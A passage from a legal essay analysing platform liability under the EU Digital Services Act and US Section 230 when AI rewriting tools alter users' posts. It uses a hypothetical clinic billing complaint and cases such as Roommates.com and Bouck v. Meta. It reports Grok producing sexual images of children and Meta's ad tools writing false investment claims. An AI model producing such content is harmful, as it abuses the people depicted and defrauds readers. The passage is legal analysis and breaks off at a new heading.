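The patient can presumably delete the post after discovering the change, but that would not restore the original or let readers know what happened. If the platform was only tidying the style, the best route is a complaint to the national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. It can order a platform to stop a breach and can fine it, or ask a court to fine it, up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. To get compensation, the patient must prove a loss, such as the cost of answering the clinic's lawyers. An out-of-court body is cheap for the user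 and normally decides within 90 days, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

The clinic is better placed, because Article 16 lets "any individual or entity" report information it considers illegal, whoever wrote it. The clinic could report version D, the headline "Clinic overcharges patients", in the same way.

A notice gives the platform legal knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". That is difficult in a billing dispute, since the platform has not seen the accounts. But the platform may have the patient's draft, which shows that the patient never made the accusation. The draft does not prove the accusation false, but it does mean that nobody is vouching for it. If the platform has already lost the hosting exemption by rewriting the post automatically, the clinic does not need a notice to defeat it,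 but sending one may still be the quickest way to get the sentence removed.

Removal is an imperfect result for both the clinic, which wanted a correction, and the patient, who loses a complaint that was defensible as written. Restoring the original post would serve the patient better and withdraw the false claim. Article 16 does not require this, but under recital 51 a host's response to a notice should target the illegal item without unduly affecting users' freedom of expression. The patient could cite this recital to argue for restoration.

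### Very large platforms

Articles 34 and 35 apply most easily to rewriting, although they give neither the patient nor the clinic a personal remedy. Very large platforms must assess the systemic risks that arise from how they design and run their service and its "related systems", which include algorithms and so plainly include a rewriting model. The risks include harm to freedom of expression and civic discourse, which a small slant could cause across millions of posts. Recital 79 suggests considering how many people a risk affects and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. For rewriting, the difficulty of restoration depends a lot on whether the platform keeps the originals.

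Platforms must assess these risks every year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include redesigning a feature or testing an algorithm. A platform might measure how often its model drops hedges, or show authors the deleted words. Article 35 also lists prominent labels, but only for a "generated or manipulated image, audio or video", not for text. The EU's AI Act deals separately with machine-readable marking.

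Platforms must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. Under recital 85, these documents include data from testing the platforms' algorithms. Unlike the patient or the clinic, a regulator could therefore find out whether a model dropped the hedges because of its training or because of the platform's instructions.

The Commission has begun to use these articles against platforms' own systems. In November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of its "For You" feed (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). It was concerned that the feed kept recommending similar videos, for instance about sadness or body image. This is a useful precedent for rewriting because the harm came from the cumulative effect of TikTok's system, and no single video had to be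 illegal.

A case against Meta shows the limits of yearly assessments. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk from scam ads on Facebook and Instagram stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Some ads used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. Meta can reply to the findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

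The investigation of Grok, the AI model built into X, is closer to rewriting because it concerns AI that altered material on a platform. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), users asked Grok to change photographs of real people, and it produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve with more contested harms if they cannot enforce the rules in a case like this. A rewrite that drops a hedge is usually legal and hard to notice, so the Commission is unlikely to make rewriting a priority.

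### Are services that generate text intermediaries?

Bassini and Palumbo note on Verfassungsblog that in the Grok case, the Commission may be able to act against X but not necessarily against Grok itself. This gap matters little for a rewrite button inside a social network, which the DSA already covers, but much more for a separate writing assistant, which the DSA covers only if it is an intermediary.

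Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service under the DSA. The DSA classes search engines as intermediaries but doesn't specify which of its three types (mere conduit, caching or hosting) they belong to. Lorente and Gardhouse place them under hosting because search engines store users' queries to personalise results, and add that the legislators rejected a separate category for search engines. They call ChatGPT a hybrid of search engine and platform because it searches the web and stores prompts and the customised chatbots that users create.

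The argument is weakest on storage, because someone who searches for a dentist wants an answer and may not care whether anyone stores the question. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that modern search cannot work as users expect without keeping their input. Even if they are right, this shows only that the service hosts what users type, not that it hosts what the model writes back. For a rewriting tool, the user's draft would then be hosted information, but the rewrite might not be.

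Bassini and Palumbo are more sceptical, citing an argument by Edwards and colleagues that users of generative AI provide only the prompt, while the system produces the output. If producing output counts as creating content, the provider looks like a publisher, which the DSA does not treat as an intermediary. This argument is persuasive for an essay generated from a one-line request, but much less so for version A of the clinic post, where the user supplied everything except one letter.

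They would still like the DSA, or a regime based on it, to apply. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk cover general-purpose models before companies build them into products, so they can miss risks from the interface and other components. For example, a test of the model alone would have missed the slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues traced to X's own instructions.

Ershad Tavanadoost's student thesis, *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), proposes a new category of "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries" for services that combine passing on information, processing it and generating content. That category describes a rewriting model better than "host" or "publisher" does, but legislators would still have to decide who is responsible for version C and whether its author is entitled to reasons.

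The Commission has meanwhile applied the existing categories, designating ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026, with the extra duties applying by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience, and that the chat function does not necessarily search the web. They think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

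If so, OpenAI would have to consider what happens when people ask ChatGPT to improve a draft. But the designation would not give users a right to complain to OpenAI if the rewrite changed their meaning, because Articles 20 and 25 apply to online platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

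## Creation or development: the American limit on immunity for editing

Section 230 contains none of the DSA's duties to explain decisions or handle complaints, so in the United States much more depends on whether the platform has immunity. A platform has no immunity for information that it helped to create or develop. For more than twenty years, American judges have been deciding how far a service can change someone's text before it counts as a developer of that text. Their answer suits the clinic complaint better than the European tests do, because it depends far more on what the change did than on who supplied the words.

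### The penalty for editing

Before 1996, an online service could reduce its legal risk by not looking at what it carried. CompuServe, an early subscription service, carried a newsletter about broadcast journalism called Rumorville. A competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe over items from April 1990, one of which called the competitor's new database a "start-up scam". According to the Southern District of New York's *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), CompuServe had no opportunity to review the newsletter before its publisher uploaded it. The court ruled for CompuServe, finding that it had no more editorial control than "a public library, book store, or newsstand" and would be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements.

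The online service Prodigy had promoted itself as a family-oriented network and compared itself to a newspaper. It used software to screen messages for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" could delete messages. An unidentified user wrote on its "Money Talk" board that a share offering by the brokerage Stratton Oakmont was "100% criminal fraud". Prodigy objected that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day, but in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Ain (1995) held that it was a publisher because of its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control". Ain thought that a service which attracted customers by policing its boards should accept the legal consequences, and that the market would compensate it for the extra risk.

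Congress did not want services to face that choice, so it passed Section 230 to reverse the *Stratton* reasoning. As Kozinski explained in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), that reasoning made a service that filtered some messages liable for all of them, while a service that ignored every problem escaped liability.

Neither case involved rewriting. Prodigy removed whole messages and left the others as their authors wrote them, so the history is clear evidence that Congress wanted to protect deletion, but much weaker evidence of what it wanted for alteration. Kozinski distinguished removing users' content, which Congress meant to protect, from creating content, which it did not. A rewriting model does some of both, since it removes the user's sentence and replaces it with another.

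### The statute's wording

The central rule, Section 230(c)(1), forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Section 230(f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online, but Congress did not define "creation" or "development". The words "in part" mean that a user and a platform can both be responsible for the same sentence. Since the rule covers only information provided by "another" provider, it does not protect a platform for content that the platform is itself partly responsible for creating or developing.

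Companies with rewriting tools can also point to Section 230(f)(4), which defines an "access software provider". The US Code (2017) defines this as a provider of software or tools that do any of several things to content, including "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" and "organize, reorganize, or translate" it. Summarising is close to digesting, and automatic translation falls under "translate". The US Code (2019) shows that Congress did not change this definition when it amended Section 230 in 2018.

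The list in (f)(4) only helps to decide who can claim protection. An access software provider counts as an interactive computer service if it gives multiple users access to a server, and a platform does not lose that status because its software translates posts. Whether the translation is still information from "another" provider is a separate question under (f)(3). A company that runs a forum is also an interactive computer service, but that status does not protect what its own staff write there.

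A platform could reply that it would be strange for Congress to include translators and then deny them protection for translations. That is a fair point about faithful translations, but a poor defence of one that turns "may have billed me" into "billed me", because the patient never provided that information in any language. Congress may also have had converting file formats in mind as much as translating between human languages, since "translate" appears in the same line as "cache" and "subset".

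### When an edit becomes development

In 1999 a handyman named Robert Smith emailed a website about stolen art to report Ellen Batzel, a lawyer he had worked for. He wrote that she had boasted of being descended from a senior Nazi and that he believed her old European paintings were wartime loot. Ton Cremers, head of security at Amsterdam's Rijksmuseum, ran the site in his spare time. He made small wording changes, sent the email to his subscribers and posted it online. Batzel denied the story and sued both Smith and Cremers. She said she had lost several prominent clients because of it and that it had prompted an investigation by the state bar association.

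A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Batzel v. Smith* (Berzon, 2003) that Cremers had not developed the email. The majority reasoned that Congress had wanted to protect services that edit, and that publishers normally edit what they print while "retaining its basic form and message". Development therefore had to be "something more substantial than merely editing portions of an e-mail".

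One of Cremers's edits may have changed the meaning of what Smith wrote. Gould (2003), dissenting when the full court declined to rehear *Batzel v. Smith*, wrote that Cremers had deleted "the key word 'some'" from the description of the inherited art. If so, the published version extended a claim about some of Batzel's paintings to all of them. The deletion may have attracted so little attention because Smith's accusation would have been damaging either way. But it shows why an edit shouldn't be judged by its size, since a model that drops "some", "may" or "I think" removes only a word or two but can make a claim broader or more certain.

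Gould wanted a much stricter rule. He argued that "development" ordinarily means changing information in any way, adding to it or presenting it in a new way, and that choosing to publish something also lends it credibility. Under this rule, Cremers would have lost immunity. Taken literally, the rule would also deny immunity to a platform that corrects "clinc", so services would again be safer if they left everything alone.

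The second part of Berzon's opinion could matter a good deal for silent rewriting. Smith said he had never expected his email to appear online. The court held that Section 230 protects a service only if a reasonable person in its position would conclude that the author provided the information for publication on the internet, and it sent the case back for the lower court to decide that question. In the clinic example, the platform knows which sentence the patient meant to publish. It would have some difficulty arguing that the patient provided "The clinic billed me twice" for publication if the patient had never seen that sentence.

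Five years later the Ninth Circuit adopted a better test than the size of the edit. Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. It required every subscriber to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose from menus what they would accept in a roommate. Fair-housing groups argued that this was illegal discrimination. Kozinski, writing for eight of eleven judges, refused immunity for the questions, for the profiles built from the answers, and for the search system that used those answers to hide listings. He allowed it for an open box marked "Additional Comments", although some of the comments were plainly discriminatory, because the site asked for nothing in particular and published them as written.

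He reasoned that "development" cannot mean any improvement to content, because the exception would then eliminate the immunity. It also cannot be limited to content that comes entirely from the website, because the statute includes development "in part". He defined developing content as "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", which is the material-contribution test.

Roommates.com had not edited anyone's prose, but Kozinski gave examples of how the test would apply to a website that did. A site that corrects spelling, removes obscenity or trims for length keeps its immunity if the edits are "unrelated to the illegality". A site loses its immunity if it deletes "not" from a user's message that somebody "did not steal the artwork", because the deletion turns an innocent message into a libel. The examples are not binding as a ruling on the facts would be, but they are the clearest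 guidance American law offers on altered text. They also reconcile the test with Batzel. Kozinski wrote that Cremers' changes to spelling, grammar and length had not contributed to the libel, though he did not discuss the word "some".

Roommates.com's main defence was that each subscriber, not the company, took the final step of publishing a profile. Kozinski answered that a cinema projectionist may press the last button before a film appears, but is not the film's sole producer. He called the profiles a "collaborative effort". On that reasoning, a platform that rewrites a patient's sentence has still contributed to it, even if the patient sees a preview and presses "Post".

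The opinion also gives platforms some support. Kozinski wrote that courts should resolve close cases in favour of immunity, because Congress meant to spare websites the cost of fighting lawsuits as well as losing them. In his view, only a website that very clearly takes part in developing the illegality should lose immunity.

Judge McKeown, dissenting in part with two colleagues, objected that the majority had confused immunity with liability. The objection is serious for rewriting, because a judge deciding whether a deleted hedge contributed to a libel has to consider what would make the sentence libellous, and the immunity was supposed to avoid that dispute. But the question seems hard to escape if the statute's phrase "in part" is to mean anything, and a judge can at least compare two short texts early in the case without hearing witnesses.

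The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, adopted the test in 2014. Sarah Jones had sued TheDirty.com, which Gibbons described in *Jones v. Dirty World Entm't Recordings* as "a user-generated tabloid primarily targeting nonpublic figures". Anonymous users sent in posts about her, and the site's operator, Nik Lamas-Richie, chose which submissions to publish and added his own comments. A jury awarded her $338,000. VanHofwegen's case brief, *Jones v. Dirty World Entertainment Recordings LLC*, notes that the staff changed submissions only by deleting material.

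The trial court had denied immunity because it considered Richie's encouraging comments, together with the site's name, "adoption and ratification" of the posts, according to Raysman (2014). The appeals court disagreed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2014) explains that Richie commented after the posts went up, so he could not have contributed to what was defamatory in them, and that Jones had not claimed Richie's comments were themselves defamatory. The National Law Review adds that selecting and editing the posts did not make the site their developer.

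Jones shows how narrow the test is. Richie was an editor in the ordinary sense and probably approved of what he published, yet he was immune because he had not contributed what made the posts defamatory. The deletions did not matter because nobody showed that they had made a harmless post defamatory. A rewriting platform can therefore endorse a user's accusation and remain immune, but it may lose that immunity if it carelessly removes a hedge.

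### Software that transforms

In these cases people did the editing. Courts have applied the same reasoning to software, and generally with more sympathy for the service.

In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, the Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune from liability for a search result it had reformatted (Sutton, 2016). Colin O'Kroley had searched for himself on Google and found a result from a digest of Texas judgments that read "indecency with a child in Trial Court Cause N . . . Colin O'Kroley v Pringle". He had never been in a case about indecency. His own lawsuit came after one in the digest, and anyone who clicked the link could see that the two were unrelated. He sued for $19.2 trillion. The court reasoned that removing spaces and altering the font were a publisher's traditional editorial functions, even when software performed them. Google remained immune even though it kept the result up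 after O'Kroley complained.

O'Kroley's best argument was that the ellipsis joined his name to somebody else's crime. Sutton replied that Google "did not add the ellipsis to the text", because it was already in the digest's preview. That decided the case, but it left open what would have happened if Google's software had added the ellipsis.

In *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (Garland, 2019), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, fourteen locksmith companies sued Google and other search engines over listings for scam locksmiths. The listings came from the scammers, but the search engines' software added to them by turning the addresses into pins on a map. The plaintiffs called the result "enhanced content", so altered that it had become new, according to *D.C. Circuit Issues Sweeping Pro-Section 230 Opinion*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's internet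 law blog.

The court disagreed. According to LexBlog, it thought the engines had merely "translated" the addresses into another format, and it considered it important that the software treated scammers and honest locksmiths alike. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Issues Strong CDA 230 Ruling* quotes the plaintiffs' account of a harder case, in which a scammer's website mentioned only the Washington metropolitan area and a local area code, and the engines turned this into a specific point on the map. The court protected that pin too, because it was as precise as the scammer's information allowed.

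This is the most useful precedent for a platform defending version C. The map showed a vague location as an exact one, much as version C states the patient's suspicion as fact, and people looking at the map could well have thought the pin marked a shop. The platform could add that its model shortens all posts the same way and doesn't single out clinics.

I don't find the comparison convincing, however. A program that deleted "not" from every message would be even-handed and would still produce libels. Even-handedness mattered in the locksmiths' case because they were complaining about the scam, which the scammers had created before any pin existed. The clinic is complaining about the deletion. The scammer's website also gave no location, so the pin filled a gap, but the patient said "I can't prove it", and a sentence that claims certainty contradicts that.

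Facebook failed to secure immunity for a transformation that looks even slighter. Its "Sponsored Stories" turned a member's click on a company's Like button into an advertisement with the member's name and photograph, the company's logo and a statement that the member "likes" the brand. Members sued over the commercial use of their identities. According to *Facebook "Sponsored Stories" Publicity Rights Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* on Goldman's blog, they alleged that Facebook was "deceptively mistranslating members' actions" and gave them no control over it. Koh (2011), in *Fraley v. Facebook, Inc*, granted part of Facebook's motion to dismiss but refused it immunity, because on these allegations it was partly the information content provider of the ads. *Prometheus Bound* attributes the result to Facebook's sole control over whether a story appeared.

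At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Facebook mistranslated anything. Goldman thought Facebook was at the edge of the immunity and regretted the reasoning. But the difference from the locksmiths' case is fairly clear, because a fake listing is fraudulent with or without a pin, while a click on a button becomes an advertisement only when somebody makes it into one. The members did not object to the information they had provided.

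### Two steps for the clinic complaint

The cases can be reduced to two steps:

1. Did the service change the text?
2. If so, did the change supply what makes the text unlawful?

If the answer to either question is no, the service keeps its immunity. A court can answer the second question by imagining the same lawsuit over the user's original draft. If the clinic could have sued just as well over that draft, the platform's change did not contribute materially to the alleged illegality.

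Version A changes the text, but adding the missing letter to "clinc" has nothing to do with any harm to the clinic, so the platform is immune. Kozinski gave nearly the same example. The analysis would differ if a spelling correction replaced an unfamiliar clinic's name with the name of a better-known clinic nearby, because the second clinic would have had no complaint about the original text.

Version B is also easy to decide under American law, though it was not under EU law. The platform may well be the information content provider of the sentence it wrote, "I'd be grateful for advice", but nobody would sue over that sentence. The claim about the clinic is still the patient's. An American court would have no reason to ask whether the new opening optimised the post's presentation.

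The platform probably loses immunity for version C if its software published the sentence automatically. The software deleted the words that made the complaint cautious, and their absence is why the clinic is suing. Calling the edit a trim for length doesn't help the platform, since Kozinski protects trimming only when it is unrelated to the illegality.

The case is still less certain than the one with the deleted "not", because removing "I think" and "may have" strengthens an accusation that was already there rather than reversing the sentence. The platform would argue that the draft had already damaged the clinic and that the model only made the damage somewhat worse. If a court found the draft defamatory as written, that argument could succeed, especially given the instruction to decide close cases in favor of the service. If the draft was a lawful expression of suspicion, the clinic's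 case would rest entirely on the platform's deletion.

Suppose instead that the patient used the platform's button, saw version C and posted it. The patient is then an information content provider of the accusation because they chose to make it. The platform can say that it offered a neutral tool, like the dating site in an earlier Ninth Circuit case, Carafano v. Metrosplash, where a prankster used the site's forms to post a false profile of an actress. Kozinski explained that the site in that case had done nothing to "enhance the defamatory sting" of the profile. But the prankster wrote the lie and the forms only displayed it, whereas here the tool turned the patient's careful sentence into a reckless one. Kozinski's projectionist example suggests that the patient's approval makes the patient responsible without relieving the platform. No court has decided this, and a judge might well think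 that an adult who reads five words and publishes them is their only author for legal purposes.

Version D fails more clearly. The patient did not write "overcharges" or refer to other patients, so the platform created the headline, and the question of development hardly arises. The search-engine cases give the platform little help, because in O'Kroley Google had copied the words from the source. The platform would have to argue that its model's headline is a kind of digest, and American courts have only begun to consider how far Section 230 covers text from generative tools.

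Section 230 could also protect the patient. Its central rule covers any "user" of an interactive computer service, and Berzon relied on that word to hold that Cremers was eligible. If the platform silently published version C under the patient's name, the patient could say that the accusation came from another information content provider, the platform. If a court also protected the platform, the clinic would have nobody to sue. Berzon had the same worry about Smith's email. If Cremers were immune however he had obtained it, and Smith were not answerable for a publication he never intended, the result would be "nearly limitless immunity". That is a strong reason to deny the platform protection for such silent changes.

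### Excerpts

The two steps are hardest to apply when a service only leaves words out. The patient wrote, "I can't prove it, but I think the clinic may have billed me twice." A search preview could display this as "the clinic … billed me twice". The preview uses only the patient's words, in their original order, and the ellipsis shows that something is missing, but the meaning is still the same as version C's.

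If immunity depended only on who supplied the words, this excerpt would be fully protected. It might not be under the material-contribution test, because in Kozinski's example deleting "not" forfeits immunity even though only the user's words remain. But courts are used to treating excerpts as selection, which Batzel protects, and a preview has to omit most of a page. Goldman concluded from the trial court's ruling in O'Kroley that Section 230 bars liability for search snippets "however prepared", and thought the appeal seemed to confirm it.

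Goldman's own discussion of the appeal gives reasons for doubt. In *Search Engine Snippets Protected By Section 230* (2016), he points out that the ellipsis in the digest let the court avoid two awkward issues. Google's software had assembled the parts of the snippet, so in that sense the snippet was Google's own editorial expression. And readers might have taken the two fragments for one statement. O'Kroley had argued as much in the trial court, blaming Google's algorithm for putting the fragments side by side, according to *Want To Scrub Google Search Results In The US?* on the same blog, but he offered no evidence of how people read them. If a better-funded plaintiff produced a survey showing that readers saw a single accusation, Goldman thinks Google would arguably have constructed new meaning from someone else's words, as in the example of the deleted "not".

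Such evidence would make cases about excerpts expensive to litigate. Judges usually decide immunity early so that the service can avoid a trial, but what readers understood is a question of fact, and two surveys can easily produce different results. A court could avoid some of this difficulty by comparing the excerpt with its source and checking whether the omission removed a denial, a doubt or a change of subject. That would be manageable for a one-sentence post but much harder for a summary of four hundred reviews, although courts have protected services that combine users' star ratings into an overall score.

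The way a platform displays an excerpt also matters. Goldman suggests that the O'Kroley ruling may rest on an unstated assumption that people know search previews are incomplete and will check the page before relying on one. He also compares the ruling with cases in which a link to the source defeated a defamation claim because it clarified the statement. Both ideas help a platform whose preview has a visible ellipsis and links to the patient's full post, but not one that presents the same five words as if they were the whole post.

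## How American courts treat text produced by generative tools

O'Kroley and the locksmiths' case involved software that reformatted what other people had supplied, whereas generative tools compose new sentences. American judges have only recently begun to decide who provides those sentences under Section 230. The most useful decisions come from lawsuits over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta's software may take an advertiser's message and write several more. Two judges have treated AI-written text as possibly the platform's own, but both were ruling on the claimants' allegations, before anyone had proved what the software did.

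### From Forrest to Bouck

In 2019 the Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest learned that fraudsters were using his name and picture on Facebook to sell fake cryptocurrency investments. He sued in California in 2021 and lost the next year, mainly because of Section 230. He then amended his complaint, and in June 2024 federal judge Casey Pitts let part of it proceed. According to Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, Forrest alleged that Meta's software "drives and ultimately determines" how a finished ad looks, partly by using generative AI to produce versions that people are more likely to click.

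Judge Pitts admitted that Forrest had not clearly explained how the tools contributed to the ads. But Section 230 is an affirmative defence, so Meta had to show that it applied, and could not do so while the tools' role was in dispute. Goldman thinks the judge rewarded a vague complaint. He compares the case to Goddard v. Google, about fifteen years earlier, in which Google kept its protection despite allegedly suggesting additions to scam ads.

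The allegations were more specific in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), a case in the Northern District of California. Investors had seen ads in which well-known financiers, such as Bank of America's Savita Subramanian, appeared to promote free trading groups. The ads led to WhatsApp chats where scammers recommended shares in a small Chinese company. According to the court, the share price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in about a week and then collapsed to 15 cents. The investors say they lost more than $300 million.

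Their complaint named three of Meta's tools, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes the judgment's descriptions of them. Flexible Format chooses the layout and placement of an ad. Dynamic Creative recombines pictures and text. Advantage+ Creative also uses generative AI to write variations of the advertiser's text for different audiences, alter images and add buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group. The scammers allegedly used these tools to run at least 86 variations of the ads featuring Subramanian.

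Chief Judge Richard Seeborg illustrated the third tool with an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had requested an ad asking people if they were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced some ads with that question and others that invited readers to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system". The software had added the claims that the income was steady and that a proven system produced it, and an investor could rely on either.

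In his ruling of 24 March 2026, Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such things without inspiration from the scammers, but wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta". Meta argued that its tools were neutral and only offered advertisers a menu of options. Seeborg replied that, according to the investors, Meta's software had also generated some of the false statements. He therefore refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

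Bouck is the closest American ruling to a rewrite button inside a social network. A patient who approves the rewrite "The clinic billed me twice" is in much the same position as an advertiser who runs a suggested ad. Seeborg did not think the advertiser's role made the text the advertiser's alone.

The ruling has a weakness, though, because the Reuters experiment showed only that the tool could write false claims, not that it wrote the ones these investors saw. And the idea of a celebrity endorsing a secret trading group came from the scammers. A stricter judge applying the material-contribution test might have asked whether Meta's additions made the ads unlawful in any way they weren't already. Seeborg could leave that question for later because he had to assume the allegations were true.

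### AI that distributes or removes

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2026), which concerned a very similar fraud. The claimants were financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated. One ad used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida adviser, with invented quotations. People who responded joined a WhatsApp group where someone posing as Suddeth recommended a Chinese healthcare stock, which later lost roughly 90% of its value within minutes.

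According to the complaint, the scammers uploaded the false material themselves, and Meta's machine-learning systems decided who would see it. The claimants argued that Meta had "developed" the ads by increasing their visibility and impact. Judge Seeborg wrote that this alleged nothing more than "facilitation". He relied on earlier Ninth Circuit cases about recommendations and a dating app, which held that such features help users communicate but are not themselves content.

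The two complaints may well describe the same advertising system. The investors' lawyers alleged that Meta's software had written part of the ads, but Suddeth's lawyers did not, and Seeborg gave them 21 days to amend. The rulings are therefore good evidence of what a claimant has to allege, but not of what the software did in either fraud.

The distinction between writing and ranking almost reverses the European emphasis in Coyote, where a company could lose the hosting exemption because it controlled how information was shown. American protection for ranking may also shrink. The Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* (2026) reports that concurring judges in a recent Ninth Circuit case, Doe v. Meta, pressed for a narrower rule on algorithmic recommendations. Trial courts still apply the broad rule. Goldman's *Section 230 Ends Lawsuit by Twitter Premium Subscriber* describes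 a case in which a federal court in Texas protected X against a claim that it had amplified an upsetting post.

Section 230 protects AI moderation in the same way as human moderation. Jeremy Ryan, who sold digital art, sued X for suspending seven of his accounts and argued that X could not rely on Section 230 because an AI system had made the decision. Judge William Orrick rejected this argument in December 2024. Goldman's *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230* quotes him as saying that nothing in the statute's wording removes protection from a company that moderates with AI. The content on the accounts was Ryan's, whether X or its software had decided to suspend them.

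A platform whose model deletes the patient's post would be in X's position, and the patient would probably lose a lawsuit over the deletion. Ryan v. X is much less help to a platform whose model replaces the post with version C. The clinic would then be suing over a published sentence, and the court would have to decide who provided it.

### The end of Bouck, and what is left

On 11 June 2026, less than three months after the investors' success, Seeborg dismissed Bouck under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA). The act bars large class actions under state law over misrepresentations connected with buying or selling certain securities. Congress passed it to stop investors from avoiding the stricter requirements of federal securities law.

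Meta argued that if its software had helped write the fraudulent ads, as the investors claimed, the case was about false statements by Meta that had led people to buy shares. The investors replied that the ads had only persuaded them to join a chat group and had not mentioned the company's stock. The Northern District of California found that they were trying to "have it both ways". If the statements mattered to the purchases, SLUSA applied, and if they did not, the claims failed anyway. The court dismissed the case but allowed the investors to sue again under federal securities law.

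On 17 July Orrick dismissed two related cases, Daigneau v. Meta and Irving v. Meta, for the same reason. The plaintiffs in both cases had also alleged that Meta helped create the ads, according to Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. They have appealed, Mealey's reported in *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026).

For federal securities claims, Supreme Court precedent defines the "maker" of a statement as whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. Seth Oranburg, a law professor, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026) that a platform whose AI has that authority over an investment ad may be its maker. No court has decided this, and Goldman doubts that the investors will bring a federal securities claim, because such claims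 are hard to plead.

SLUSA would not affect the clinic, because it bought no shares. The clinic could still cite Seeborg's March reasoning on Section 230, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges.

Forrest's case may eventually provide better evidence, although some records are missing. On 10 August 2026 the court found that Meta was grossly negligent in failing to preserve data about how it optimised the scam ads. It reasoned that any sensible social media company would know its tools for "optimizing or otherwise altering published content" were central to Section 230. Goldman reports that where Meta lacks complete delivery data for an ad, the court will infer that Meta used every optimisation it had created for that ad. Meta must also pay Forrest's legal fees for the dispute.

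An inference like the one in Forrest could matter a good deal for rewriting. If a platform discards the original post and nobody can show what its model changed, the platform would normally benefit, but under such an inference it might not.

### Are new words the platform's own?

Goldman offers one reading of Bouck in which Section 230 does not cover new material that a model generates, as distinct from material it repeats from its index or its user. Several people had defended a similar position before the ruling. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that the statute "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content that is later challenged as illegal. According to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, law professor Jess Miers also regards providers as at least partial creators, because chatbots are tightly controlled systems that reflect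 their developers' intentions.

Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, answers the usual objection that a model only recombines what other people have written. Baughman cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before and are still liable for the result. Baughman, who represents a claimant against Google, adds that the victim of an accusation invented by a chatbot has no human author to sue. That argument is persuasive for an invented accusation but less so for a rewritten post, because the patient who wrote the original is at least a possible defendant.

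Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, take the opposite view. They argue that a generative tool depends on what the user enters and works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. Courts already treat tools that suggest keywords or target an audience as neutral for that reason. On this view, the scammer remains the sole provider of a scam ad, no matter how much of it the software wrote.

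Their best reply to Bouck is the narrower point that, even if Meta should lose its protection, Seeborg could have relied on Meta's alleged material contribution to the ads without calling the language Meta's creation. They argue that a contributor is liable for aiding a fraud only if it knew of the fraud or intended it, but the creator of a false ad can be directly liable under federal advertising law without intent. A platform that accepted some responsibility for a rewrite might therefore still have good reason to resist being called its author.

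Neutrality is a difficult standard to apply to these tools. Goldman complains that Roommates.com used the phrase "neutral tools" five times without defining it, and that no court has defined it since. Advantage+ Creative is meant to make every ad perform better. That may sell more televisions when the ad is honest, but a fraudulent ad performs better by deceiving more people. The same is true of targeting, which Suddeth protects, so the argument for treating Advantage+ Creative differently has to rest on the new words it generates.

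Version C adds no new words, so a platform could cite Goldman's reading of Bouck in its defence. It could also argue that its model shortens every post in the same way. The clinic would do better to rely on material contribution and Kozinski's example of the deleted "not" than on Seeborg's remarks about creation. Version D, "Clinic overcharges patients", is a much easier case for the clinic under Bouck because the platform's software wrote the accusation.

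Some scholars doubt that the existing categories will be enough. Goldman, quoted in Reason, suggests that the law might come to treat the model and its user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. Miers expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity. She also thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them, which the patient did not do.

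### Summaries of other people's content

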